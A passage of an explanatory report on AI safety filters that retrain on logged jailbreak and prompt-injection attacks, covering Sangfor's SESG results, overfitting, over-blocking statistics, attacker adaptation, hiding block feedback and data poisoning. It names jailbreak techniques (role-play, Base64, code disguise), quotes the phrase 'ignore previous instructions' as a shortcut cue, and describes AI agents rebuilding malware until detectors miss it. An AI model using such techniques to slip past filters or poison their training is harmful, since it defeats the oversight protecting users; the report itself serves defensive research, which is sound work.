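| Classical-Chinese rewriting | 72.68 | 96.65 | 96.24 | 93.59 |
| Territorial-sovereignty misinformation | 21.56 | 98.98 | 99.12 | 18.80 |
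| Physical-harm misinformation | 60.96 | 99.21 | 99.22 | 70.05 |
| Gambling facilitation | 52.42 | 98.61 | 98.20 | 86.35 |
| Role-play framing | 84.13 | 98.44 | 97.87 | 94.49 |
| Mathematical-symbolic obfuscation | 57.95 | 97.00 | 97.00 | 92.52 |

AdaptiveGuard never updated itself on the two kinds of misinformation because its detector did not treat false claims in ordinary sentences as unusual. On the other four threats, the detector picked out only 20–60% of the examples. The team still gave AdaptiveGuard all of SESG's examples for those four, so its scores on them are probably higher than they would have been with its own detector.

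The filter's general ability hardly changed. Over the six rounds, its scores rose slightly on five public benchmarks and fell 0.24 points on the sixth, a moderation test from OpenAI. That score dropped four points in the gambling round, then mostly recovered. SESG tracks these benchmarks but doesn't use them in its deployment test, so even a larger drop would not automatically have stopped a release.

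The method also worked with other base models. The team repeated all six rounds on three models with 2 billion to 8 billion parameters, and every final score on the six threats was above 95.

### How strong the evidence is

Everyone who wrote the paper works for or with Sangfor. The first author was an intern at the company, and several others are at the University of Science and Technology of China. The team has published its nine test sets, so outsiders can run other filters on the same requests. The release does not include the company's customer traffic or its collection of 100,000 plain requests.

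Sangfor also seems to have used the same test sets to decide whether a version was ready and to report its final results, since the GRPO scores that led to the extra training also appear in those results. Repeatedly checking a filter against one test set can inflate its score somewhat, although the effect is probably small with at most a few attempts per round. The test set for physical-harm misinformation has only 56 harmless requests, too few to show whether the filter wrongly flags 1% or 3% of such requests.

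Three of the test sets come from published attack methods instead of Sangfor's traffic, which makes them a useful check. They contain only harmful requests, so precision is always 100% and their F1 scores make detection look better than it is. Converting those scores into miss rates gives a clearer comparison:

| Attack method | Missed by the original filter | Missed after six rounds |
|---|---|---|
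| CC-BOS | 40% | 11% |
| DeepInception | 30% | 6% |
| LogicBreak | 44% | 14% |

The team produced the CC-BOS and LogicBreak attacks by running the published methods on harmful requests, and took the DeepInception attacks from data released with that method. Retraining helped considerably against all three, but the filter still missed more than one in ten attacks from two of the methods. Its advantage over other filters was also smaller on these attacks. Qwen3Guard, an open filter about a third of its size, missed only about 4% of the DeepInception attacks without this retraining.

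The comparison is also uneven on the six threats from customer traffic, because Sangfor's categories of harm follow local content rules and include damaging the country's reputation and denying its state institutions. Google's ShieldGemma scored almost zero on territorial-sovereignty misinformation. Ming and colleagues partly attribute this to its focus on English, but a filter may also let such statements through because its developers never meant to block them. The improvement in Sangfor's own filter is better evidence for the method, because the company used the same definition of harm before and after retraining.

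So far SESG handles only single requests and single exchanges, because these make up most of Sangfor's customer traffic. An attacker who spreads a harmful task over a longer conversation could avoid giving SESG a complete example to train on.

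## Overfitting to attacks already seen

A filter retrained on logged attacks can overfit, learning the details of those attacks instead of what makes a request harmful. It still catches repeats of those attacks, but it may miss new ones, block harmless requests that look like old attacks, or stop catching attacks it caught before retraining.

### Many records, few methods

Someone who wants a jailbreak can copy one instead of inventing it. *Do Anything Now* (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from public platforms. Of the 7,308 accounts that shared prompts there, 803 had created at least one jailbreak. People who copy a prompt often change only the harmful question at the end. Piet and colleagues therefore compared only the first 150 characters when they looked for copies of JailbreakChat templates in other communities. This method misses copies with a reworded opening.

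A log of 10,000 attacks may therefore hold only a dozen distinct methods. During training, engineers adjust the filter to reduce its average loss, a number that is high when the filter gives a wrong answer with confidence. Grouped by method, the part of the average that covers attacks is:

average loss = Σ (n_m / N) × L_m

Here n_m is the number of records that use method m, N is the total number of attack records, and L_m is the filter's average loss on that method. Each method's weight is its share of the log. Suppose that eleven common methods fill almost the whole log:

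| | Eleven common methods | One rare method | All records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 9,990 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Missed | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Miss rate | 0.1% | 100% | 0.2% |

This filter misses every example of the rare method, yet its overall miss rate is 0.2%. Learning the rare method perfectly would lower that rate by only 0.1 percentage points. A method that isn't in the log has zero weight, so training does nothing to stop the filter from missing it. If every method counted equally, the filter's overall miss rate would be about 8.4%.

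### Learning a shortcut

Near-copies also share wording and layout, which a filter can use as a shortcut. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, studied this in defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that tries to override an application's instructions. They describe the conditions for a shortcut as:

I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent of x; z)

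φ(x) is a surface feature of the prompt x, such as a particular phrase, and z is its label. I measures how much knowing one thing reveals about the other. Taken literally, the condition cannot hold when all the labels are right, because intent then determines the label completely. But a phrase like "ignore previous instructions" may predict the label almost as well, and it is much easier to learn.

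A defence can also learn to use the position of text in a prompt as a shortcut for detecting attacks, because injected instructions often come near the end. Li and colleagues gave Llama 3, an open language model, prompts that each contained two harmless exam questions. The original model refused 4% of the second questions. After training with StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, it refused 90% of them, but only 6% of the first questions. StruQ changes the model instead of adding a separate filter, but a filter trained on similar examples could learn the same shortcut.

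### How the choice of test hides the problem

Engineers usually set aside a random part of their data for testing. When the data are full of near-copies, the filter has already trained on close variants of almost everything in the test.

Suppose a log holds 1,000 attacks from January to June. Nine methods appear throughout and account for 900 records. A tenth appears only in June and accounts for the other 100. The older methods also have 100 records in June. Suppose the filter catches 99% of attacks that use a method from its training data and 40% of all others:

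| Test set | Methods in the training data | Share of test attacks using a new method | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 200 records | All ten | 0% | 99% |
| All 200 records from June | Nine | 50% | 69.5% |
| All 100 records of the tenth method | Nine | 100% | 40% |

The random split makes the filter look almost perfect because it puts about 80 examples of the tenth method in the training data. Splitting by date gives a better estimate of how the filter would do next month, although the result depends on how many new methods appear. Holding out a whole method shows how the filter handles a new kind of attack, but someone first has to sort the records by method.

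Engineers can also hold out a whole data source from training. The filter is then tested on unfamiliar harmless text as well as unfamiliar attacks, so the test can reveal both false positives and missed attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation called Gate AI that holds out one dataset at a time, removes duplicates across datasets and fixes the threshold at a low false positive rate.

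### Attacks from unfamiliar families and sources

A filter that catches a harmful request can miss the same request when it is disguised. Yang and colleagues gave Llama Guard 100 plainly worded harmful requests, and it caught 72%. They then disguised the same requests in three ways. The filter caught 50% when SmartGPT split each request into pieces for the model to join, 20% when Code Chameleon hid it in computer code, and 12% when it was in Base64, a standard way of encoding text.

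In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested filters on unfamiliar sources at a larger scale, using 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets of attacks and harmless text. The filters were linear probes, like the low-compute first check in Anthropic's system. Fomin first tested them on random splits of the data, then on each dataset in turn after training on the rest, counting two datasets of attempts to extract a secret password as one.

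The main measure was AUC, the chance that a filter scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 with held-out datasets. This means the filter ranked about 4 in 1,000 such pairs wrongly with random splits and 88 in 1,000 with held-out datasets. Across four models, the AUC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

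Results varied widely between the datasets held out of training. The filter caught 91% of AdvBench, a list of harmful requests, but only 43% of HarmBench, a similar collection. It also made more mistakes on harmless text from a source it hadn't trained on. It wrongly flagged about 1% of emails from the former energy company Enron after training on other Enron emails, but 17% after training on none.

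The way researchers assemble these datasets explains part of the drop. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so a filter can label their prompts correctly just by identifying the dataset. Another classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the same model activations 89% of the time. Accuracy also fell by 12.5 points across five datasets that contained both attacks and harmless prompts, so single-label datasets do not fully explain the drop.

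The drop in detection on new types of attack can be much smaller. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, trained a filter based on BERT, a small language model. It caught 98% of jailbreaks when they split the data at random into training and test sets. They then left each of five types of jailbreak out of the training data in turn, and the filter caught between 92% and 100% of the type left out. It did worst on "ethical appeals", which give the model a moral reason to break its rules and have little in common with the other types.

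Their test was easier than Fomin's. Nearly all the jailbreaks came from one collection, and three of the five types were variations on giving the model special privileges. A classifier with just over 80% accuracy assigned most of the type labels, so some examples of a held-out type probably remained in the training data. Still, the results suggest that a filter can recognise a new method that resembles familiar ones.

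### Harmless requests that look like attacks

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured over-blocking with 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as computer security and the instructions developers give to models. They took 872 from public collections, choosing them by subject, and wrote the other 600 to resemble attacks. Two people independently judged whether each prompt in a sample of 200 was harmless, and they agreed on 199.

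Their best filter scored an F1 of 0.988 on the ordinary test set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of its harmless prompts. This test was fairly careful, since they never put rewordings of the same prompt in both the training and test sets. But the filter wrongly flagged 31% of the security-related prompts from public collections and 48% of those written to resemble attacks. These prompts were deliberately difficult, so a service with few security-related requests would have far fewer wrong blocks.

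Changing the threshold could not fix the problem. In one training run, the filter wrongly gave 32% of the difficult prompts a score of at least 0.9 out of 1. Shire and Kim tried every threshold on three kinds of filter, training each five times. No threshold kept the F1 score at 0.95 or higher while wrongly flagging 10% or less of the prompts from public collections. The lowest average rate of wrong flags they could reach was 23%.

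Security vocabulary was part of the cause. A simple list of suspicious words and patterns caught only 3.5% of attacks in the ordinary test but flagged 23% of the difficult harmless prompts. The training data may also have contributed, because GPT-4o-mini had reworded all the harmless training prompts taken from public collections. Text in its original human wording may therefore have differed from what the filters were trained on.

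Li and colleagues tested the effect of individual words more directly. They took 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, such as "override", and removed those words:

| Filter | Flagged with the words | Flagged without them |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

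The words explain most of PromptGuard 2's mistakes and more than half of ProtectAI's. Deepset flagged nearly everything with or without them, so its problem was broader.

Filters do not have to react to these words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several filters on harmless prompts containing one, two or three trigger words. Granite flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three, while ShieldGemma and the paper's own LLaDA-Guard flagged none. But a filter that never flags anything would also score perfectly on this test, so engineers also need to measure how many harmful prompts each filter catches.

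### Forgetting old attacks

Retraining on a new attack can make a filter worse at detecting older ones. To measure this, engineers keep test examples of every earlier attack and run them again after each update.

Tehabsim and colleagues showed that the trade-off can be large. They studied MTK, a detector that compares each prompt with 800 harmful and 800 harmless reference prompts. On three of the four models they tested, it caught 4% or less of SAA, an attack that adds a machine-generated string to a harmful request. The team replaced 200 of the harmful reference prompts with imitations of SAA and reset the threshold to keep false positives near 5%. The table shows detection on Llama 3, Vicuna and Mistral, the model on which it had caught the most SAA attacks:

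| Model protected | SAA before | SAA after | Eleven other attacks before | Eleven other attacks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |

On Llama 3 and Vicuna, the detector got better at catching the new attack but moderately worse at catching the others. On Mistral, it got worse at everything. Replacing the same number of prompts with ordinary harmful ones hardly changed the results on Llama 3 and Vicuna. On Mistral, detection of the other attacks fell only to 41.7% with this replacement, so the SAA examples caused most of the damage there.

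Retraining can also make a filter worse at recognizing harmless requests. This may be why the filter that Yang and colleagues updated in full, using only attacks, had an F1 score of just 80% on 954 ordinary prompts. Because 640 of those prompts were harmful, a filter that flagged every prompt would also score about 80% if the team calculated F1 for harmful prompts. The retrained filter may therefore have flagged nearly everything.

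Yang and colleagues also updated one filter on ten attacks in sequence and concluded that it remembered the earlier ones. But they report testing the filter on each attack only right after it had trained on that attack. To show that the filter remembered the first attack, they would have needed to test it on that attack again after the tenth update.

### Changing the training data

Removing near-copies from a log stops the same prompt from appearing in both training and test data, and keeps a popular template from dominating the training loss. But there is little evidence that it helps filters catch new attacks. Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, but all of these were harmless, so removing them would not have given the filter any new kinds of attack to learn from. Engineers should still count the copies of each prompt, because the counts show which attacks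 people use most.

They could instead keep every record but give each method the same total weight. In the earlier example, each of the ten records of the rare method would then count about 83 times as much as before, and so would any wrong label among them. When Fomin gave smaller datasets more weight, accuracy on held-out sources fell by 0.5 to 1 point. Balancing the categories of attack lowered it by 0.8 points. Weighting can increase a rare method's influence on the filter, but it cannot supply examples of a method that nobody has recorded.

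Hard harmless examples are safe prompts that look like attacks. They are meant to stop a filter from labeling a prompt as an attack because of suspicious wording alone. Shire and Kim found that adding such examples almost eliminated wrong blocks on prompts they had written themselves. On prompts from public collections, the rate of wrong blocks stayed far above their 10% target, even when they added more examples. They did not test whether hard examples from similar public sources would have worked better. A provider can collect hard examples from the wrong blocks in its log, which come from its own users.

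Keeping old training data is the most direct protection against forgetting. Sangfor does this, and its filter's scores on earlier threats held up well over the six reported rounds. Ming and colleagues did not repeat the rounds without the old data, so they cannot show how much it helped. Keeping only difficult records is risky, since both Sangfor's filter and the self-labelling filter that Piet and colleagues tested did worse when trained that way.

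### Bringing in new testers

In their paper on Constitutional Classifiers++, Cunningham and colleagues warn from their experience developing and deploying the filters that a team that relies only on synthetic benchmarks can overfit to a limited set of test cases. Automatic tests let engineers improve a filter quickly, but each time they choose the version with the best score, they fit it slightly more closely to that test. Cunningham and colleagues recommend regular attacks by human testers as well.

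For one comparison, the team tested on about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work had never gone into training. This keeps a tester's habits from appearing in both the training and test data. But the team also used this test set to choose the weights for combining two filters, which may have made the combined results look slightly too good. The effect was probably small, since equal weights worked nearly as well for the main combination.

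Before testing its two-stage system, the team replaced four of the eight forbidden questions. The team gave testers the old questions and the scoring guides, which improved the attacks they submitted. No one in the paid testing programme found a jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with considerable effort and automated tools. The results of human testing therefore depend heavily on who the testers are and how much time they have.

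The team also found that software bugs could create effective jailbreaks. Testing the filter alone would miss a bug that kept some text from reaching it, so the paper recommends testing the whole service.

### Training from a written policy

A provider can also generate training examples from a written policy, as Anthropic does with its constitutions. Staff can include a dangerous subject before anyone has asked about it and request harmless examples on the same subject. The number of training examples for each attack then no longer depends on how often the attack appears in the log.

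Rewriting the policy greatly reduced wrong blocks by Fable 5's biology filter. But a policy mainly covers subjects, and attackers also invent ways to disguise their questions. Anthropic had trained its earlier pair of filters on examples based on a policy, and testers still got past them by splitting up or disguising their questions. Checking the answer together with the prompt helped because it gave the filter information that more training examples could not provide.

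Machine-written examples can also create new shortcuts if the model writes them in a recognisable style. None of these studies compared a filter trained from a policy with the same filter trained from a log, so it is unclear which approach works better against new attacks. Developers can combine the two, using the policy for broad coverage and the log to find where the filter fails in practice.

### When close fitting is worthwhile

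If most attackers copy known methods, a filter that fits those methods closely may stop more attacks than one that generalises better. Suppose a service receives 950 attacks that use known methods and 50 that use new ones:

| | Closely fitted filter | More general filter |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate on known methods | 0.1% | 3% |
| Miss rate on new methods | 60% | 40% |
| Known attacks missed | 1 | 29 |
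| New attacks missed | 30 | 20 |
| Total missed | 31 | 49 |

At these rates, the closely fitted filter misses fewer attacks as long as new methods make up less than about 13% of the total. It can also be quick to repair, as Yang and colleagues found with AdaptiveGuard.

A provider cannot learn from blocked requests alone what share of attacks use new methods, because the filter misses many of the attacks that do. That share can also rise when attackers change their prompts to get past the filter. The table counts every miss equally, which is reasonable for insults or spam but not for help with a biological weapon, where one new method could matter more than hundreds of copied ones.

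## How attackers adapt to a filter that learns from them

A filter influences which attacks it will face next, because attackers drop the methods it blocks and share the ones it misses. A log of blocked requests gives a misleading picture of this process, called adversarial selection, because the methods that spread are the ones the log records least.

### A model with two methods

Suppose attackers send 10,000 harmful requests in a month. They use method A for 90% of them, and the filter blocks 95% of those. They use method B for the other 10%, and the filter blocks 20% of those.

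| | Method A | Method B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks sent | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Blocked | 8,550 | 200 | 2.3% |
| Got through | 450 | 800 | 64% |

B looks like a curiosity in the log, but it accounts for most of the successful attacks. If attackers copy whatever succeeded, 64% of the next month's attacks will use B. Each month of copying changes the ratio of B to A as follows:

new ratio = old ratio × (miss rate on B / miss rate on A)

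The miss rates are 80% and 5%, so the ratio grows 16-fold each month. If nobody updates the filter, the next two months look like this:

| Month | B's share of attacks | Attacks blocked | Attacks that got through | B's share of the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8,750 | 1,250 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 64% | 4,700 | 5,300 | 27% |
| 3 | 97% | 2,255 | 7,745 | 86% |

Blocks fall by about three quarters while successful attacks rise sixfold. An operator who watched only the blocks might think that attackers were giving up. The log eventually shows the change, but by the time B makes up most of the entries, more than three quarters of attacks are succeeding.

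### Retraining in proportion to the log

Now suppose engineers retrain the filter on 1,000 attacks after the first month. To keep the sums simple, assume that every 100 examples of a method halve the filter's miss rate on that method and do nothing for the other one. The result depends heavily on the mix of examples:

| Mix of training examples | Method A | Method B | Attacks that get through in month 2 |
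|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0 | 0 | 5,300 |
| Same as the log | 977 | 23 | about 4,370 |
| Same as all attacks sent | 900 | 100 | about 2,560 |
| Equal numbers | 500 | 500 | about 170 |
| Same as the successful attacks | 360 | 640 | about 75 |

If the engineers copy the log's proportions, nearly all the training goes to a method that the filter already handles well. The last mix works best, but the engineers can't calculate it from the log, which contains no successful attacks. Equal numbers of each method work almost as well, and the engineers would only have to sort the log by method and add synthetic variants of B, because the log has just 200 examples of it.

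These results depend on some strong assumptions. One is that all attackers find out what worked and copy it. If only a fifth do and the rest carry on as before, B's share rises to 21% instead of 64%. Another is that the two methods take equally long to use. If B takes ten times as long and attackers choose methods by successes per hour, its share rises only to 15%. The model also leaves out anything the filter learns about B from examples of A. The tests on held-out methods in the previous section suggest this can be a lot when two methods are similar but very little otherwise.

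### The filter as a player in a game

Spam researchers studied this contest long before chatbots existed. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described it as a game in which a filter and a spammer each have costs and gains. Their spammer changes a message only if this condition holds:

cost of the change < gain from getting the message through

They argued that standard methods for dealing with drift were not enough, because those methods account for data that changes over time but not for data that changes in response to the filter.

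Researchers tested a spam filter that anticipates a spammer's changes, using 2,893 messages from a linguistics mailing list, of which 481 were spam. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the researchers simulated a spammer who knew exactly how that filter worked and could make up to 20 small changes to each message, it missed all 481. The filter that anticipated the changes missed only 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. Against a spammer with a different set of possible changes, it missed 164.

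The second filter had a large advantage because its designers knew what the spammer could change and what each change would cost. The spammer also assumed that the designers had not planned for any changes. An AI provider has to guess all of this about its attackers.

When Dalvi and colleagues let a spammer and a spam filter keep adapting to each other, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Features that the spammer exploited in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and the following filter no longer treated them as signs of spam. Each new filter was trained only on the latest round's messages, so keeping older training data might have weakened the cycle.

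Other researchers asked how to design a filter that has to commit itself before attackers respond. Economists call this a Stackelberg game: a leader moves first, and a follower sees the move and reacts. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, applied it to spam because senders can test a filter before they choose their messages. If w stands for the filter's settings and R(w) for the mail that senders would produce in response, then:

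best filter = the w that minimises loss(w, R(w))

Ordinary training minimises a spam filter's loss on past mail. Brückner and Scheffer trained ordinary and game-based filters on small samples of old messages and tested them on later ones from four collections. The best game-based filter was significantly better than a standard classifier in 69 comparisons and worse in six. It did little better than ordinary filters on the collection that covered only a few months, probably because the spam had hardly changed.

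Moving first mattered less than taking the spammer into account at all. Compared with an earlier model in which both sides choose at the same time, the best filter did better in 16 comparisons and worse in 14. The benefit of the game-based filters also shrank as the training set grew, so it is less relevant to a provider with millions of records. The spammers whose mail was in the collections had been reacting to other filters, so the test could not show how they would have responded to these.

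When a filter adapts much faster than its attackers, the attackers can in effect be the ones moving first. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, give the example of a spam filter that retrains every couple of hours, facing spammers who change their messages once a week. Nearly all of each week's spam reaches a filter that has already adapted to that week's messages, so the spammers do best by choosing messages that will still work after the filter adapts. Ride-sharing drivers have done something similar by going offline together until the pricing algorithm raised fares.

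In one of the paper's models, people just wanted a better score, like applicants for a loan, and both sides did better when the filter adapted faster than they did. That result seems to favour frequent retraining, but a benefit to the other side is not a reason to retrain when that side wants help with a weapon. A chatbot filter also may not be the faster side. Sangfor's system takes 16 to 24 hours to produce a new version, and an attacker can try a new wording in seconds.

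### Whether retraining ever settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, extended these ideas to any model that changes the data it predicts. A bank that charges a borrower more because it predicts a default may make the default more likely. For a filter, let θ stand for its settings and D(θ) for the requests people send while it is in use. The filter is stable if retraining it on those requests produces the same filter again:

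θ_stable = the θ that minimises average loss on D(θ_stable)

The best possible filter satisfies a different condition:

θ_best = the θ that minimises average loss on D(θ)

In the first formula, the requests stay fixed while engineers look for the best settings, whereas in the second they change with each setting the engineers consider. A stable filter is therefore the best one for the attacks it currently receives, but attackers might have responded to a different filter with attacks that were easier to catch.

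Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the gap between the stable model and the best model with a biased coin whose odds depend partly on the prediction. Let μ be how strongly a visible clue predicts the result and ε how strongly the prediction changes it. The stable model gives the clue a weight of μ/(1 − ε), while the best model gives it μ/(1 − 2ε). If both μ and ε are 0.2, the weights are 0.25 and about 0.33. If the prediction has no effect, ε is zero and the weights are equal.

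Retraining is certain to reach a stable point only under three conditions:

- The loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount γ and so has a single lowest point.
- The loss is smooth, so its slope changes no faster than some rate β when the settings or the data change.
- People respond weakly enough. A change in the settings moves the data by at most ε times as much, and ε is less than γ/β.

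Each retraining then multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. After ten rounds, at most about 0.1% of the original distance remains if εβ/γ is 0.5, and at most about 35% if it is 0.9. Under similar conditions, the stable filter is also close to the best one.

If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never produce a stable model. In the paper's simplest example, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. Retraining makes the model alternate between predicting 1 and 0 forever. Attackers who changed methods every time the filter learned to block them could cause a similar cycle.

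A cleverer procedure than retraining would not solve this in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding a stable point can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies that no player would gain by changing alone. Computer scientists doubt that any efficient method exists for finding one. The proof concerns the worst case, so a stable version of a particular filter might still be easy to find.

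The guarantee probably doesn't cover modern filters, because most are neural networks, whose loss is not strongly convex. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that even when all three conditions hold, retraining approaches the stable point without reaching it, so engineers have to decide when the changes are small enough to stop. The theory also assumes that the same filter always attracts the same requests, but if a provider brought back last year's filter, attackers would already know what got past it.

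A filter that trains only on what it blocks can be stable and still miss every attack. The definition of stability above also counts missed attacks, with correct labels. Suppose instead that engineers retrain only on the log of blocked requests, and that every attacker has switched to method B, which the filter never blocks. The log contains no new attacks, so the filter learns nothing about B and stays stable while every attack gets through.

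### Do updates make attacks more expensive?

Updates may be worth making even if the contest never settles, because attackers have to pay for each new method. A rough measure of the price is:

cost per success = work needed to develop a method / successes before the filter learns it

If a jailbreak takes 40 hours to develop and works 2,000 times, each success takes the attacker just over a minute of work on average. If the filter learns to block it after 20 successes, the average rises to two hours. Retraining can therefore discourage attackers even if the filter doesn't block every attack.

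Some evidence supports this view. The shared jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues studied changed slowly enough for an unchanged filter to catch most of them nine months later. Many people also copy jailbreaks instead of inventing their own, so when a filter learns a popular template, everyone using it has to find another.

Jailbreaks may have changed slowly because the old ones still worked, rather than because new ones were hard to develop. Piet and colleagues think that jailbreaks changed partly because providers trained their models to resist the known ones. If so, stronger defences could speed up the change. They left out attacks made by automated search because these were less common and needed more expertise. That was reasonable for data from 2023, but AI models have since made such attacks easier to develop.

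Filters don't affect all spam techniques equally. Pu and Webb described some techniques as going extinct and others as coexisting with the filters. Irwin and Friedman's *Spam Construction Trends* later formally defined these two outcomes and applied the definitions to 169,274 spam messages collected over five years. If some attack methods can survive alongside a filter for years, an update may make one method harder to use while leaving an easy alternative unaffected.

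The strongest recent evidence against the cost argument comes from malware detection, not from prompt filters. In September 2026, Anthropic described a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, that targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them connected with Ukraine. Groups like this used to build custom tools, use them until security companies learned to detect them, and then pay for new ones. GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware. When a product did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected, then prepared it for use. People stepped in mainly to improve the workflow.

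Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, and that capable attackers can now evade a detection faster than defenders can create one, "at least in theory". That qualification matters because the account gives no figures for how long a rebuild took or how often it worked. In the formula, automation reduces the work needed to develop a method. If development time fell from 40 hours to one, a method that worked only 20 times would take three minutes of work per success instead of two hours.

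Every test of a chatbot's prompt filter leaves a record linked to an account, because the filter runs on the provider's computers. By contrast, attackers can often test an antivirus product on their own machines, where its maker may never learn of the tests. The AI lab that sent Claude 12,000 different attempts to extract its reasoning also automated its tests, and Anthropic could see the whole series. GTG-20006 used Claude for its rebuilding, so Anthropic could see that part of the loop, which security companies could not. If a group switched to a model on its own hardware, the provider could no longer see the rebuilding, but the group would still have to send it test prompts.

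The cost argument seems sound for the many people who copy jailbreaks from one another, but weak for a well-funded group that can automate the search for new ones. To deter such a group, a provider has to make testing the filter expensive or risky, for example by charging for refusals, as Anthropic does in some categories, or by linking the accounts that run the tests.

### What a block tells the attacker

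Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knew everything about the filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called this unrealistic and studied how much an attacker could work out by testing the filter. They found efficient ways to do this for simple linear filters, and these worked on real spam data. Keeping a filter's design secret therefore offers limited protection if anyone can see its verdicts.

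Early mail filters revealed very little because blocked messages simply vanished, leaving spammers with no reliable sign of which tactics worked, as the news site 150sec recounts. A chatbot can't do this, since the person is waiting for a reply. The provider can only choose what kind of reply to give and when to take further action:

| Response | What an attacker learns | What happens to an honest user |
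|---|---|---|
| Clear notice | Immediately, that this request failed | Can reword the request, complain or look elsewhere |
| Silent downgrade | Little, until they check the answer | May trust a worse answer |
| Delayed ban | That something they did recently led to a ban | Loses the account and may not know why |

A clear notice gives an attacker the most useful feedback, but the provider can limit that feedback by naming a broad category and leaving out the score, as Anthropic does. An honest user needs to know that the filter stopped the request and roughly why, but doesn't need the score. The provider can also restrict or charge for repeated attempts.

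A silent downgrade is harder to justify because the filter can't separate attackers from honest users. If about half of the flagged requests are harmless, as in the earlier example, secretly downgrading them all would mislead as many honest users as attackers. It may also mislead honest users more effectively, because someone who wants working malware can test what they receive, while a student who gets a weak answer about a virus may have no way to notice. Anthropic dropped its covert limit on AI research requests after users protested.

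Secrecy also has drawbacks for the provider. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies a decision-maker who hides a rule from the people it affects. These people have to guess the rule, so the decision-maker no longer knows what they are responding to. The paper finds that designing a rule on the assumption that their guesses are close to the truth can go wrong. An AI provider could face the same problem with honest users. If biologists wrongly believed that naming any bacterium would trigger the filter, they would start writing vaguely, and the provider might mistake this for an attempt to hide something.

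Publishing a filter's rule doesn't remove the burden on honest users. *Strategic Classification*, from 2015, models a decision-maker who publishes a rule and people who then adjust to it. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives an example in which everyone who scores 50 or more is qualified. Because people can inflate their scores slightly, the decision-maker does best by setting the pass mark at 52. This perfectly separates qualified from unqualified people, but those with scores of 50 or 51 must make an extra effort to pass. When engineers tighten a filter against disguised attacks, a security researcher may likewise have to explain at length why a routine question is harmless.

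A delayed ban hides which request gave the attacker away. If the provider bans an account a week after the decisive request, the account holder may have sent a hundred others in the meantime. The delay also gives investigators time to gather evidence, which should reduce the number of wrongful bans. But the attacker keeps access during the delay. Someone who sent 20 requests a day using method B would get about 112 answers in that week. A delay might be acceptable for spam or fake reviews but would be reckless for biological weapons.

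The provider can also combine these measures by blocking each request immediately with a plain notice and delaying only the ban. The attacker would still learn that the request had failed, but not what linked it to their other accounts. The provider would need to give a reason with the ban and offer a working appeal, since honest users can't dispute a vague explanation.

### Planted examples

An attacker who knows that a filter learns from its traffic may try to damage it by planting examples in its training set, which researchers call data poisoning. The filter may then miss more attacks or block more harmless requests. Blocking harmless requests can also help attackers, because a provider that receives enough complaints may loosen the filter for everyone.

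This problem has existed since filters began learning from their users. Dalvi and colleagues set it aside by assuming that nobody had tampered with the original training data. Mail providers could not safely assume this, because they retrained on messages that users reported as junk, and spammers could open accounts and submit reports themselves. By the end of the 2000s, researchers had shown that planted messages could make a spam filter block legitimate mail, and had proposed testing the effect of new messages before training on them.

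The same weakness appears in security planning. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) examines algorithms that use attackers' behaviour to learn how best to position defences. These algorithms were designed on the assumption that attackers behave truthfully, so an attacker who fakes their preferences can steer the defender towards a worse plan. The paper proposes ways to reduce the loss.

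In June 2026, Huang, Chang and colleagues reported in *Rapid Poison* that a small share of planted examples could badly damage a filter retrained with Rapid Response. Before publishing, they told the companies they thought might be affected.

One defence is to limit how much any account can contribute to the training set. The limit has to cover synthetic variants as well as original records. When Sangfor's system generates 2,000 harmful examples from 30 confirmed ones, each original accounts for about 67 on average, so an attacker who supplied one of the 30 could influence the filter far more than a single record would. Attackers can also open many accounts, so a limit on each group of linked accounts would be stronger, if investigators can find the links.

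Providers can also screen examples before using them. Huang and colleagues had a language model check each incoming attack for signs of tampering. It let through about 10% of the planted examples and wrongly rejected about 4% of the genuine ones. Genuine attacks look suspicious too, so this is harder than ordinary filtering. In a separate test, they replaced the model that writes the variants with one hardened against manipulation, and the damage disappeared. They warn that their attacks were fixed and that an attacker who adapted to the defences could do much better.

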